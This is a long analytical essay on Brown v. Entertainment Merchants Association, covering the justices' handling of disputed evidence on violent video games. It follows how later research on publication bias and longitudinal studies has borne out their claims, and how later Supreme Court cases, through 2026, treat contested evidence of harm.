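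*Applying Rational Basis Review to the First Amendment?* objects that Breyer called his test strict but applied something closer to rational basis review, the most lenient test. It describes him as deferring "to majority rule". Justice Kennedy, who joined the majority in *Brown*, had written in an earlier case that deference is "antithetical to strict scrutiny". But Breyer did ask for more than a rational basis. He said that California had "considerably stronger evidence" than that standard would require, and he relied on several kinds of study and on the agreement of professional bodies. A single psychiatrist's claim that comic books caused crime, such as Wertham's, would not have met Breyer's standard.

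In practice Breyer's standard was close to Callahan's, which required only reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. They reached opposite results partly because they counted different things as harm. Callahan looked for psychological or neurological damage to the player and discounted evidence of aggression towards others. Breyer considered teaching a child to be aggressive a harm in itself to that child, so he gave the studies of aggression full weight.

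### Nudity and violence

In his last argument, Breyer compared *Brown* with *Ginsberg*. Under *Ginsberg*, a state may stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a nude woman. After *Brown*, a state could not stop the shop from selling him a game in which he binds, tortures and kills a woman, unless she was also topless. Breyer thought such violence could be at least as harmful to children as pictures of nudity. *Ginsberg* had required only a rational basis for believing in the harm, and California had better evidence than that, so he thought the case for its law was even stronger.

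Post, who had helped write a brief supporting the industry, explained why the comparison did not persuade the majority. He read *Ginsberg* as treating the magazines as obscene for minors, which meant that selling them to minors was unprotected and strict scrutiny did not apply. Breyer replied that the Court had said in *Ginsberg* that the magazines were not obscene, and had later described the case as resting on a compelling interest in protecting children. Post himself found the Court's reasoning in *Ginsberg* unclear.

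The law treats sex and violence differently because of a long history of restricting sexual material, and Breyer's example shows that the difference does not rest on evidence about which is worse for children. But the example does not show which rule is wrong. A judge troubled by the inconsistency could allow states to restrict violent games, or could require them to prove that sexual magazines are harmful.

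### Alito's middle position

Alito voted with the majority but shared some of Breyer's worries about its approach. He objected that people could not tell which games the law covered. The first requirement in obscenity law is that the material be "hard core" sexual material, which was uncommon in mainstream entertainment when the Court set the test. The first requirement in California's law was that the player be able to kill or maim a human figure, and such violence is common in ordinary entertainment. At oral argument, California's lawyer offered to apply the law only to games unsuitable for minors just short of 18, but Alito replied that the Supreme Court cannot rewrite a state's law.

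Unlike Justice Alito, Breyer did not think the law was too vague. He asked why "kill" and "maim" were harder to understand than "nudity", the word in the law the Court had upheld in *Ginsberg*. He also thought the industry's own raters showed that people can identify games unsuitable for children. His disagreement with Alito was about drafting, however, and a state could have met Alito's objection with a clearer law.

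Alito urged the Court to be cautious about new technology, because its effects may become apparent only with time and legislators may be better placed than judges to assess them. He thought the majority had been too quick to treat games like books. He contrasted reading about Raskolnikov killing an old woman with an axe in *Crime and Punishment* with playing an imagined game in which the player gives the killer his own face, decides to strike, swings the axe himself and feels the blood. Even the International Game Developers Association, which supported the industry in the case, had called games "far more concretely interactive" than literature.

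Alito concluded that the effects on at least some minors "may also be quite different". He cited descriptions and videos of violent games, but no studies of their effects. Calvert and colleagues noted that his approach might leave readers wondering whether social science is needed once they have seen how violent the games are. Alito's description is a reason to investigate the effects of games, but it cannot show what those effects are.

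Breyer's more lasting point was a warning that the majority might be demanding evidence "that may not be realistically obtainable". Calvert and colleagues suggested reasons it might not be. A university ethics board is unlikely to approve a study that exposes young children to material the researchers think may harm them. Outside the laboratory, parents, friends, poverty and crime all influence a child, and researchers cannot easily separate the effect of games from the rest. If these obstacles are permanent, the majority's rule prevents a state from restricting violent games even if they are harmful.

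### How scholars judged the two approaches

Calvert and colleagues thought the majority had asked for more than social science can usually provide, because scientists weigh the evidence on each side and never prove causation absolutely. They also accused Scalia of inconsistency. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on television, he had written that nobody could demand a controlled study in which some children were deliberately exposed to indecent broadcasts, and that it was enough to know that children imitate what they see. The Court in *Fox* was reviewing an agency's reasons under administrative law, not applying strict scrutiny, which makes the contrast less sharp. But a study of violent games would face the same practical difficulty, and Scalia did not discuss it in *Brown*.

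Smith and Fallow, the industry's lawyers, also saw "remarkable variation" in how courts treat governments' factual claims in speech cases, and wrote that the majority had given "short shrift" to deference. Calvert and colleagues doubted that Breyer's approach would win five votes. They advised legislators to learn the weaknesses of their evidence before passing a law, and noted that California had agreed in 2012 to pay $950,000 towards the industry's legal costs. They thought researchers should stop relying on measures as remote from real violence as the word-completion test, and should follow the same children through childhood and adolescence.

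They also proposed a compromise in which courts could require less proof of causation, and perhaps stronger evidence of correlation, where experiments are difficult. This would answer Alito's worry about evidence that nobody can obtain, but it would not solve the problem Callahan saw in Gentile's survey, because a hundred more surveys could find the same correlation without showing what caused it.

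## What did the video game studies show, and what has later research found?

By 2011 researchers had linked violent games to aggression in experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies, but they disagreed about whether the games caused the aggression and whether the effect was large enough to matter. Aggression in this research usually means something mild, such as arguing, shoving someone or subjecting them to a loud noise in a laboratory. Researchers have much less evidence on whether games lead to violent crime.

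### The evidence in 2011

The broadest summary available to the justices was the 2010 meta-analysis that Breyer quoted, *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010). It combined more than 130 research papers from Western countries and Japan, covering about 130,000 players according to NetFamilyNews in *Fresh debate on effects of violence in videogames*. Anderson's team found a statistically significant effect on all six outcomes they examined: aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts, aggressive feelings, physical arousal, empathy and helpfulness. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, usually less than 5 per cent of the time.

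The team gave most weight to the studies it judged best designed. In these, the average correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour was 0.21 in experiments, 0.26 in surveys and 0.20 in longitudinal studies. The similarity mattered to the team's argument because a single flaw was unlikely to explain all three results.

One of the two studies that Indianapolis had used to defend its arcade ordinance shows how the experiments worked. Anderson and Dill randomly assigned 210 undergraduates to play either *Wolfenstein 3D*, in which the player shoots his way out of a Nazi fortress, or *Myst*, a slow puzzle game. Each student then took part in what seemed to be a contest of reaction speed against another student. Before each of 25 rounds, the student set the loudness and length of the noise the opponent would hear after losing. There was no opponent. A computer decided who won each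 round and played a noise to the student after each loss. The researchers counted a longer or louder blast as more aggressive, because the student believed that someone else would hear it. After losing a round, the *Wolfenstein* players chose slightly longer blasts than the *Myst* players, but not noticeably louder ones.

*Wolfenstein* and *Myst* differ in much more than violence, so randomly assigning players to one or the other cannot show that violence caused the difference in results. Hilgard and colleagues (2019) note in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* that competition or frustration might produce the results that researchers attribute to violence.

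To check that violent and nonviolent games are otherwise alike, researchers often ask people to rate them beforehand, and treat the games as matched if the ratings do not differ significantly. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2017) explain in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* that this does not work. A significant difference is a reason to reject the idea that two games are equally frustrating, but a non-significant one does not show that they are, since the test may have involved too few people to detect the difference. Critics of the research make the same mistake when they treat a non-significant result as evidence that violent games have no effect.

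In a longitudinal study published in *Pediatrics* in 2008, Anderson and colleagues followed 364 American pupils aged 9 to 12 and two groups of Japanese pupils aged 12 to 18, one of 181 and the other of 1,050. The researchers measured gaming and physical aggression during the school year, then aggression again three to six months later. In all three groups, pupils who had played more violent games at the start were more aggressive at the end than their sex and earlier aggression would predict. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited results of this kind in the 2009 statement that Breyer used.

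Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who became the best-known critic of this research, wrote to the journal to object. He argued that the researchers had ignored studies that conflicted with their views and had not controlled for other influences that could easily explain the result. Technology Liberation Front (2008), a technology policy blog, reprinted part of his letter.

### How much a small correlation matters

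Ferguson and his colleague John Kilburn (2010) criticised the 2010 meta-analysis in *Much Ado About Nothing*, published in the same journal issue. They argued that it included many studies with little relation to serious aggression, and an apparently biased sample of unpublished ones. Many researchers had used measures of aggression with no standard method of scoring. A researcher who can score noise blasts by loudness, length or a mix of the two has several chances to find an effect. Ferguson and Kilburn also thought Anderson's team had relied too much on simple correlations instead of estimates that control for other influences. They argued that all these flaws would make the effect look larger than it was, yet the final estimate was only 0.15.

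Brad Bushman, Hannah Rothstein and Anderson replied in the same issue, calling the objections red herrings. They defended including unpublished studies as a standard protection against publication bias, journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect and reject those that do not. Anderson's team had tested for that bias and reported little evidence of it. The team also argued that small effects matter when they build up over time, when much of the population is exposed or when the consequences are severe, and that violent games met all three conditions.

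The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same figure. Squaring a correlation of 0.15 gives 0.0225, so violent gaming is associated with about 2 per cent of the variation in aggression. The other 98 per cent reflects everything else, including temperament, family, friends and measurement error. Ferguson and Kilburn therefore consider the effect weak.

Suppose 1,000 pupils play violent games often and 1,000 play them rarely, and half of the 2,000 are more aggressive than the typical pupil. If gaming made no difference, each group would contain 500 of the more aggressive pupils. With a correlation of 0.15, the frequent players would include 575 of them and the others 425. If games cause the difference, a country with millions of young players would have many additional aggressive children.

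Both calculations are correct, but how worrying the second is depends on the behaviour it counts. Being more aggressive than the typical pupil might mean a few more arguments a year. Multiplying a small risk of heart attack by a large population gives a number of heart attacks, while the same calculation for games mostly counts arguments, shoves and answers on questionnaires. The second calculation also assumes that the whole correlation is causal, which is the point in dispute.

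Anderson made the public health comparison in a set of slides that charted violent games alongside known risk factors for youth violence, such as poverty, abusive parents and antisocial friends. Most of the figures came from the US Surgeon General's 2001 report on youth violence, but the figure for games came from his own meta-analysis, which measured aggression, a milder outcome. The chart therefore makes games look like a risk factor for violence based on evidence about aggression.

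### The scientists' briefs

Scientists on both sides submitted their views to the Supreme Court in amicus briefs, which people outside a case file to inform the judges. Leland Yee, the law's sponsor, filed one supporting California together with the state branches of the pediatricians' and psychologists' associations. It included a statement by 13 researchers, endorsed by 102 others, that exposure to violent games "causes an increase in the likelihood of aggressive behavior". The researchers also claimed that the games make players less sensitive to violence and less helpful.

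In a brief supporting the industry, 82 academics, doctors and industry representatives called California's evidence "profoundly flawed research". They argued that the state had no reliable evidence of psychological or neurological harm, and that its supporters exaggerated the studies' results.

A judge without training in psychology might want to know which group was better qualified. Shortly before the ruling, Sacks, Bushman and Anderson tried to answer this in *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?* (2011). They searched a database for everything that the people who wrote or signed the two briefs had published on violence or aggression.

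| | Authors of California's statement (13) | All supporters of the statement (115) | Signatories for the industry (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average peer-reviewed articles on violence or aggression | 22.31 | 10.53 | 1.21 |
| At least one peer-reviewed article on violence or aggression | 100% | 60% | 17% |
| Average original studies of the effects of violent media | 4.54 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| At least one peer-reviewed article on media violence | 100% | 37% | 13% |

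Sacks and colleagues concluded that the industry's signatories were "relatively unqualified" to give expert opinions and that the Court should reject their brief. They also noted that at least two signatories owned or worked for game companies.

Two of the essay's three authors, Anderson and Bushman, were parties to the scientific dispute. Anderson had helped write California's statement, so his publications counted towards the average for its authors. Bushman had co-written the 2010 meta-analysis and the reply to Ferguson and Kilburn. The essay names Anderson as one of the statement's authors, and a footnote discloses that all three disagreed with much of the industry's brief.

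The essay's most striking claim, that California's 13 experts had published over 338 times more articles on violent media in leading journals than the industry's signatories, is misleading. The figure comes from dividing an average of 3.38 articles per expert by an average of 0.01 per signatory. But an average of 0.01 among 82 signatories means that they had published one article between them. Without the rounding, the ratio is about 277, and one more article by the signatories would have halved it.

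Still, the gap in experience was large, and the count was a fair answer to the industry brief's claim that its signatories had "extensive experience" with research on media violence. Someone who has run these experiments is more likely to know how they work and what others have found. But the count cannot show whether the experiments were sound, and Sacks and colleagues said they were comparing credentials, not testing the claims in the briefs.

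Counting publications is an especially unreliable way to judge expertise when the dispute is about publication bias. If journals prefer studies that find an effect, researchers who find effects will publish more and appear better qualified. People who doubt that games matter may also have less reason to spend a career studying them. An outsider can also find a flaw that the specialists missed. In an experiment that Bushman and others called "long-term", participants played games on three successive days. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) objected that three days is not long-term, and that the researchers were still measuring immediate effects because the participants played again each day.

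### Publication bias in the experiments

Suppose 20 teams each run a small experiment on a game that has no effect on aggression. By chance, some will find that its players are more aggressive and others that they are less aggressive. If only the teams that found more aggression publish, a meta-analysis will show an effect that does not exist. Chance distorts the results of small studies most, so one warning sign of this bias is that published effects become smaller as studies become larger.

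Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, reanalysed the data from the 2010 meta-analysis and found this pattern in the experiments on aggressive behaviour. Hilgard wrote on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone (2017), that an unusual number of results also fell just inside the limit for statistical significance. This can happen when researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. The bias seemed worst among the experiments Anderson's team had judged best, because the team's selection had removed nearly all the non-significant results.

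Anderson's team had estimated the short-term effect on behaviour at 0.21. After correcting for bias in several ways, Hilgard and his co-authors put it at no more than 0.15 and possibly as low as 0.02, with one method giving 0.08. An experiment needs about 140 participants for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, and about 960 for an effect of 0.08. Four out of five of the "best practices" experiments had fewer than 140, too few to detect even the larger effect reliably. Hilgard concluded that "we know very little about short-term causal effects of violent games on behavior".

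Bushman and Anderson, with Sven Kepes, replied in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* (2017). They applied several corrections of their own, such as removing outliers and averaging the five most precise studies. They accepted that selective publishing had distorted what researchers knew, but most of their corrections changed the estimate only a little, so they thought the real effect was modestly smaller. Hilgard answered that some of their methods were known to correct too little. Both sides now agreed that there was some publication bias, though Anderson's team had found little evidence of it in 2010.

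Hilgard did not challenge the surveys or the longitudinal studies. He thought the surveys showed a clear correlation but could not establish its cause. He thought there were too few longitudinal studies to estimate their bias. He also found it more plausible that a child would be affected by hundreds of hours of play over a year than by a single 15-minute session.

Better experiments have since weakened the case for a short-term effect. In 2019, Hilgard and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched games by modifying a single shooting game. They randomly assigned 275 male undergraduates to play a violent or less violent version, set to easy or hard, then provoked them and gave them a chance to retaliate. Neither the violence nor the difficulty had a detectable effect on retaliation. The experiment tested only young men in a short session, and one of that size could miss a very small effect.

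*Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) tested longer exposure. Some adults played *Grand Theft Auto V*, a violent crime game, for two months, while others played *The Sims 3*, a game about running a household, or nothing. Participants took tests of aggression, empathy, impulsiveness and mental health before and after, and the researchers found no significant effect of the violent game. Two months of play is much closer to real gaming than a single laboratory session, but the experiment had only 77 participants, all adults, so it could not rule out a small effect or show what happens to children.

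Researchers who believe in the effect expect some results like these. The 2019 paper *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* points out that when the typical effect is not large, not every study will find it. This reasonably defends the theory against any one failed experiment, but it also means the small early experiments should have failed more often than the published record suggests.

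### Studies of children over time

The longitudinal studies are more directly relevant to a law about minors. Ferguson (2015) pointed out in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* that most research on games had used college students. Judges had already rejected some studies for that reason. Ferguson limited his own meta-analysis to children and adolescents, and estimated the correlation between violent games and aggression at 0.06.

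In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 longitudinal studies of more than 17,000 young people. They estimated that playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with an effect size of 0.078, after controlling for earlier aggression and the other influences each study measured. They concluded that the long-term relationship was real and meaningful.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, repeated the analysis with 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They preregistered their analysis, publishing their plan before starting so that they could not choose a method to get the result they wanted. They complained that Prescott's team had missed several studies and that some of its figures were higher than those in the original papers. Their estimate was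 0.059, and they found no sign of publication bias.

The two estimates are close, but the teams drew opposite conclusions. Before doing the analysis, Drummond and colleagues had decided not to count any effect below 0.10 as support for the theory, because flaws in the studies could plausibly produce an effect that small. They acknowledged that this threshold was open to dispute. One reviewer of their paper wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. At 0.04 their result would have supported the theory, and at 0.2 even some of the estimates in the 2010 meta-analysis would have fallen short.

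Their other results give more reason for doubt. They scored each study on six good practices, such as using a clinically tested measure of aggression, asking a parent as well as the child, and using official ratings of a game's violence. Studies that followed more of these practices found smaller effects, and those that followed the most found an average effect of 0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This last figure comes from an analysis they had not planned in advance.

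The effects were also slightly smaller in studies that followed children for longer. If violent games build aggressive habits through repetition, the effect should grow with time. But children change games and friends over several years, so their early games become a poorer guide to what they play later, which could hide some growth in the effect.

Drummond's team also found that papers citing no contrary research reported larger effects (0.114 against 0.032), and suspected that the expectations of those papers' researchers had influenced the results. The age of the studies might explain part of this gap, because older studies had fewer contrary papers to cite and also tended to find larger effects.

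Ferguson did not find support for all his earlier criticisms. He had long argued that missing controls inflated the results, but studies that controlled for more outside influences did not report significantly smaller effects.

The table below gives the main estimates of the effect on aggressive behaviour. The last column repeats the calculation with 2,000 pupils for each figure. It is only a rough guide to the longitudinal results, because those come from statistical models that control for other influences and are not simple correlations.

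| Evidence | Estimate | More aggressive pupils per 1,000 frequent players, against 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, Anderson and colleagues (2010) | 0.21 | 605 against 395 |
| The same experiments, Hilgard and colleagues' highest estimate (2017) | 0.15 | 575 against 425 |
| The same experiments, their lowest estimate | 0.02 | 510 against 490 |
| Longitudinal studies, Prescott and colleagues (2018) | 0.078 | 539 against 461 |
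| Longitudinal studies, Drummond and colleagues (2020) | 0.059 | 530 against 470 |
| Longitudinal studies with the most good practices, Drummond and colleagues | 0.012 | 506 against 494 |

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) showed in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* that choices about measurement can still change an answer. They described how researchers measured violent gaming differently in two papers that used data from the same large project in Singapore. In the first, the researchers used three questions: how often players shoot or kill other players, how often characters try to hurt each other's feelings, and how often players help each other, with the last counting against violence. In the later paper, they used four questions, two of them new, and scored violent and non-violent content separately. Either method might be reasonable,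 but a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the data can pick whichever shows an effect.

Przybylski and Weinstein removed that freedom by submitting their plan to a journal before they had results. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds about the games they played, used official ratings to decide which games were violent, and asked the teenagers' carers about their aggressive behaviour over the past month. They had predicted that teenagers who played more violent games would be more aggressive, but found no link. By the same calculation Hilgard used, detecting a correlation of 0.06 would take about 1,700 participants, so the study was too small to rule out an effect the size of the longitudinal estimates. It is better evidence against the larger correlations that Anderson's team found in surveys. By 2020 there had been perhaps 10 to 12 preregistered studies of violent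 games, and Drummond and colleagues observed that most had found no effect.

Preregistration has not ended the dispute. David Lacko and two colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published a longitudinal study in 2024. Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data in 2026 and argued that the study's conclusions were unwarranted. The Czech researchers replied that June in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2026). They tried other statistical models, ways of handling missing answers and measures of violent gaming. Some results changed with the method, but they found no consistent support for the General Aggression Model, the theory that violent media teach people aggressive ways of thinking that become habitual. They also accused Teng and Bushman of incomplete reporting.

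### How the justices' claims have held up

The majority's main conclusion, that the studies did not prove that violent games make minors aggressive, has held up well. Scalia underrated the experiments by treating the research as correlational. But Hilgard's reanalysis has since shown that the experiments were less reliable than they looked, because of a bias that Ferguson had warned about and Scalia did not mention. Scalia's claim that the effects were small is also better supported now, since most later estimates are lower than those available to him.

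His claim that games are no worse than television is harder to judge because the later meta-analyses did not compare games with other media. They neither confirm his claim nor support the 2008 experiment that Breyer cited against it.

Breyer was right that research had linked violent games to later aggression in children. When researchers on both sides pooled the longitudinal studies, they found a small positive association on average, though it was much smaller than the 0.20 in the 2010 meta-analysis, and the best studies may show none. Breyer's theory that games teach violence through repetition has gained little support. His description of the evidence as "substantial (though controverted)" was fair in 2011 but would overstate the evidence now, at least for the claim that games cause aggression.

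The professional associations were also less independent of the dispute than Breyer assumed. Anderson writes on his website that he and Douglas Gentile "did much of the updating and rewriting" of the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2009 statement, under a pediatrician as lead author. Both were leading researchers on one side of the dispute, and Gentile had run the 2004 survey that California relied on. Associations normally ask specialists to write such statements, and the academy still had to approve this one. But a judge who cites both the studies and the academy's opinion of them is partly counting the same researchers twice.

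The American Psychological Association, whose 2005 resolution Breyer cited, has reviewed the subject twice since the ruling. In 2013, about 230 scholars wrote to the association to object to its earlier policy statements on media violence. Its 2015 review again reported a consistent link between violent games and aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, but found too little research to say whether games lead to criminal violence. In 2020 the association described the link as small but reliable and gave yelling and pushing as examples of such behaviour. It also said there was insufficient evidence that games cause violent behaviour, and warned that blaming them for violence was not scientifically sound.

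The association therefore still supports part of what Breyer took from it, that violent games are linked to aggression in general. Drummond and colleagues think even this overstates the evidence, and want professional bodies to be more open about how small the long-term effects are. There is much less disagreement about violent crime, on which Breyer did not rest his argument. In 2001 Posner noted the lack of evidence that a game had ever caused a violent act, and later research has not supplied it.

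## When do courts let a legislature limit speech on disputed evidence?

The Supreme Court has upheld several limits on speech with no better evidence of harm than California had. In 1968 it let New York keep sexual magazines from minors although no study had shown that the magazines harmed them, and in 2010 it upheld a ban on advising terrorist groups based on a prediction of harm. The level of scrutiny largely determines how much proof a court demands, but it does not explain every decision.

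### Three standards of proof

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let New York punish a shop owner for selling magazines with pictures of nude women to a 16-year-old boy. State law made it a crime to sell such material to anyone under 17, and the legislature had declared that the material impaired the "ethical and moral development" of the young. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, thought it very doubtful that this was an accepted scientific fact. He cited commentators who said that studies had not demonstrated a causal link, but that one "has not been disproved either". The Court still upheld the law because the legislature's belief in the harm only had to be not irrational.

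A scientific dispute helps the challenger under the rule in *Brown*, but it helps the government under rational basis review, because a legislature that sides with some of the experts is not irrational.

*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*, decided in two stages in 1994 and 1997, falls between the two. In 1992 Congress had required most cable companies to set aside up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations. Cable companies competed with those stations for viewers and advertising. Congress feared that they would drop the stations, that some stations would then fail, and that households without cable would have less to watch. The rule burdened speech because it left cable companies fewer channels for programmes they chose. The harm was a prediction, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the law.

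The Court held that the law was content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. It said that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictive judgments and must only make sure that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence". The phrase "substantial evidence" comes from administrative law, where it means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate support for a conclusion. A judge applying this test does not decide whether Congress was right, so two legislatures could draw opposite conclusions from the same studies and both satisfy it.

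The test still requires some evidence. In 1994 the Court also required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The government had not shown that stations were closing or losing much revenue because cable companies had dropped them, so the justices sent the case back. Another 18 months of gathering evidence brought the record to tens of thousands of pages, and in 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four, with Scalia among the dissenters. By then the government could also show that the burden was small, since about 95 per cent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming.

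In *Turner* in 1997, the justices counted evidence that the parties had gathered after Congress passed the law. Breyer similarly relied in *Brown* on studies published after 2005. But the cable companies in *Turner* could challenge the new evidence before the trial judges, whereas the games industry had no chance to answer Breyer's lists of studies.

Suppose a judge has read the competing studies on some product and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it harms children. She would uphold a restriction under rational basis review, and probably under *Turner* too, as long as the studies on the legislature's side were sound enough for a reasonable person to rely on. She would strike it down under *Brown*. The government can still lose under *Turner*. Callahan applied that test to California's law in the Ninth Circuit and found too little evidence of psychological harm to players.

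### Harms that are hard to prove

Cher and Nicole Richie swore during live television broadcasts of an awards show in 2002 and 2003. The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words until 2004, when it announced a stricter policy in a ruling on a broadcast in which the singer Bono swore. It later judged the Cher and Richie broadcasts indecent under that policy. The broadcasters went to court, arguing in part that the commission had no evidence that a single swear word harms a child. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), Scalia wrote for a five-justice majority that a court may fault an agency for lacking data it could easily have collected, but should not insist on "obtaining the unobtainable".

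Scalia made no such allowance in *Brown* two years later, but the legal questions were different. In *Fox* the commission only had to show that its change of policy was not arbitrary, and the Court left the First Amendment question open. When the case returned in 2012, the broadcasters won because the commission had not given them fair notice of the new policy, and the Court again did not decide the First Amendment question. So *Fox* never established that thin data can justify a limit on protected speech. Breyer dissented in 2009 because he thought the commission had not explained its change of policy adequately, but in *Brown* he accepted the government's evidence, which Scalia rejected.

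*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is harder to reconcile with *Brown*, because the Court did decide the First Amendment question. Congress had made it a crime to give "training" or "expert advice or assistance" to foreign groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist. The challengers wanted to teach two of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, to use international law and petition the United Nations. Chief Justice Roberts held that the law restricted this speech because of its content. He applied a standard "more demanding" than intermediate scrutiny but did not call it strict scrutiny.

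The government predicted that a group might use negotiations to buy time to rearm, that unpaid help with lawful work might free up money for attacks, and that the association might give the group legitimacy. Its evidence was a finding by Congress that any contribution to such groups assists their crimes, and a sworn statement from a State Department official. Roberts accepted this evidence, writing that conclusions about national security must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence" and that the government does not have to connect every piece of the puzzle before a court gives weight to its view.

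Scalia and Kennedy joined Roberts's opinion, a year before they demanded much firmer proof in *Brown*. Ginsburg and Sotomayor were more consistent. They joined Breyer's dissent, which objected to the lack of evidence, and also demanded firm proof in *Brown*.

The Court has relaxed the demand for proof even when it said it was applying strict scrutiny. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), it upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The four justices in the lead opinion relied on the long history of such zones and on common sense, and did not require the state to prove that a smaller zone would fail. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), four years after *Brown*, five justices upheld a Florida rule that forbids judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Roberts wrote that public confidence in judges does not "lend itself to proof by documentary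 record". Scalia objected in dissent that nobody had produced evidence that the rule would improve that confidence.

### The direct causal link after *Brown*

The phrase "direct causal link" appeared again a year after *Brown*, in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board who had never served in the military, had introduced himself at a meeting as a holder of the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made such lies a federal crime, because Congress thought they damaged the reputation of military honours. Kennedy, writing for four justices, cited *Brown* and said there must be a direct causal link "between the restriction imposed and the injury to be prevented".

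This changed what the government has to prove. In *Brown*, California failed to prove a link between violent games and harm to minors. Kennedy asked for a link between the restriction and the prevention of harm, which is harder to prove because the government must show both that the speech causes the harm and that the law prevents it. If researchers had proved that violent games make children aggressive, California would have met Scalia's test, but it might have failed Kennedy's because relatives could still have given children the games.

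Kennedy required evidence that false claims like Alvarez's had lowered the public's regard for medals, even though some loss of respect might seem obvious, and he found none. The government had also not shown that truthful speech could not repair the damage. People had mocked Alvarez online and the press had exposed him. The government could publish a database of genuine recipients.

Only four justices adopted this test, so it did not bind later courts as a majority's rule would. Breyer and Kagan agreed that the act was unconstitutional, but they weighed its harm to speech against its benefits, much as Breyer had in *Brown*. They thought a narrower law could survive, and in 2013 Congress passed one that covers only lies told to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. Scalia joined Alito's dissent, which argued that the lies the original act punished have no value in themselves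 and do real harm. Scalia had written *Brown* a year before this case, but he did not apply its demand for proof because he did not think the First Amendment protected these lies at all.

### Forecasts and age checks in 2025

In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The government argued that China might make ByteDance hand over data on those users or might secretly manipulate what they saw. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that the law was content-neutral because it was based on a foreign adversary's control of the platform, so the justices applied intermediate scrutiny.

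The Court relied only on the danger to users' data. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying when it had better methods. Applying the test from *Turner*, the justices replied that even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way, the government's belief that it might was at least a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. They pointed to China's long record of collecting data on Americans and cited *Holder* for the respect due to "informed judgment". China's collection of data by other means does not prove that it will use TikTok, but *Turner* did not require such proof.

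The federal appeals court in Washington had gone further in December 2024, assuming that strict scrutiny applied and still upholding the law on both grounds. It did so although the government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected that reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought the government's interest was compelling either way.

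*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of the sites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, but the appeals court applied rational basis review and allowed it. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it 6–3. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the state may keep the material from minors because it is obscene for them. He also reasoned that checking ages burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Kagan dissented because she wanted strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might well pass it.

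In *Paxton*, Texas did not have to prove that sexual websites harm children, because the majority accepted, as the Court had since *Ginsberg*, that shielding children from such material is an important interest. A state can therefore require a pornographic site to check visitors' ages without new evidence of harm, but it needs strong proof of harm before it can require a shop to check the ages of customers buying violent games. Breyer objected to this difference between sex and violence in *Brown*, and it remains the law after *Paxton*.

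### Talk therapy and professional consensus

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) was a harder test of Breyer's reliance on professional bodies. In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, challenged the law as it applied to her. The lower courts applied rational basis review because they saw the law as regulating treatment, and speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court reversed them 8–1 on 31 March.

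Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law restricted viewpoint as well as subject, because it let a counsellor help a client accept being gay but not help one who wanted to change. The Court treats viewpoint discrimination as the worst kind of content-based law. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

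Colorado said it had acted on "mounting evidence" that the therapy "is associated with" depression, anxiety and suicide attempts (*Chiles v. Salazar*, ed. Barnett and Blackman, 2026). An association is a correlation, so the evidence as Colorado described it is open to the objection that defeated California. But Gorsuch addressed Colorado's argument that a state may restrict what professionals tell clients when most of the profession considers it harmful, and did not decide whether the evidence was good enough. He wrote that medical consensus changes and cannot mark "the outer boundary" of what practitioners may say. The American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and under Colorado's argument a state could then have banned counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

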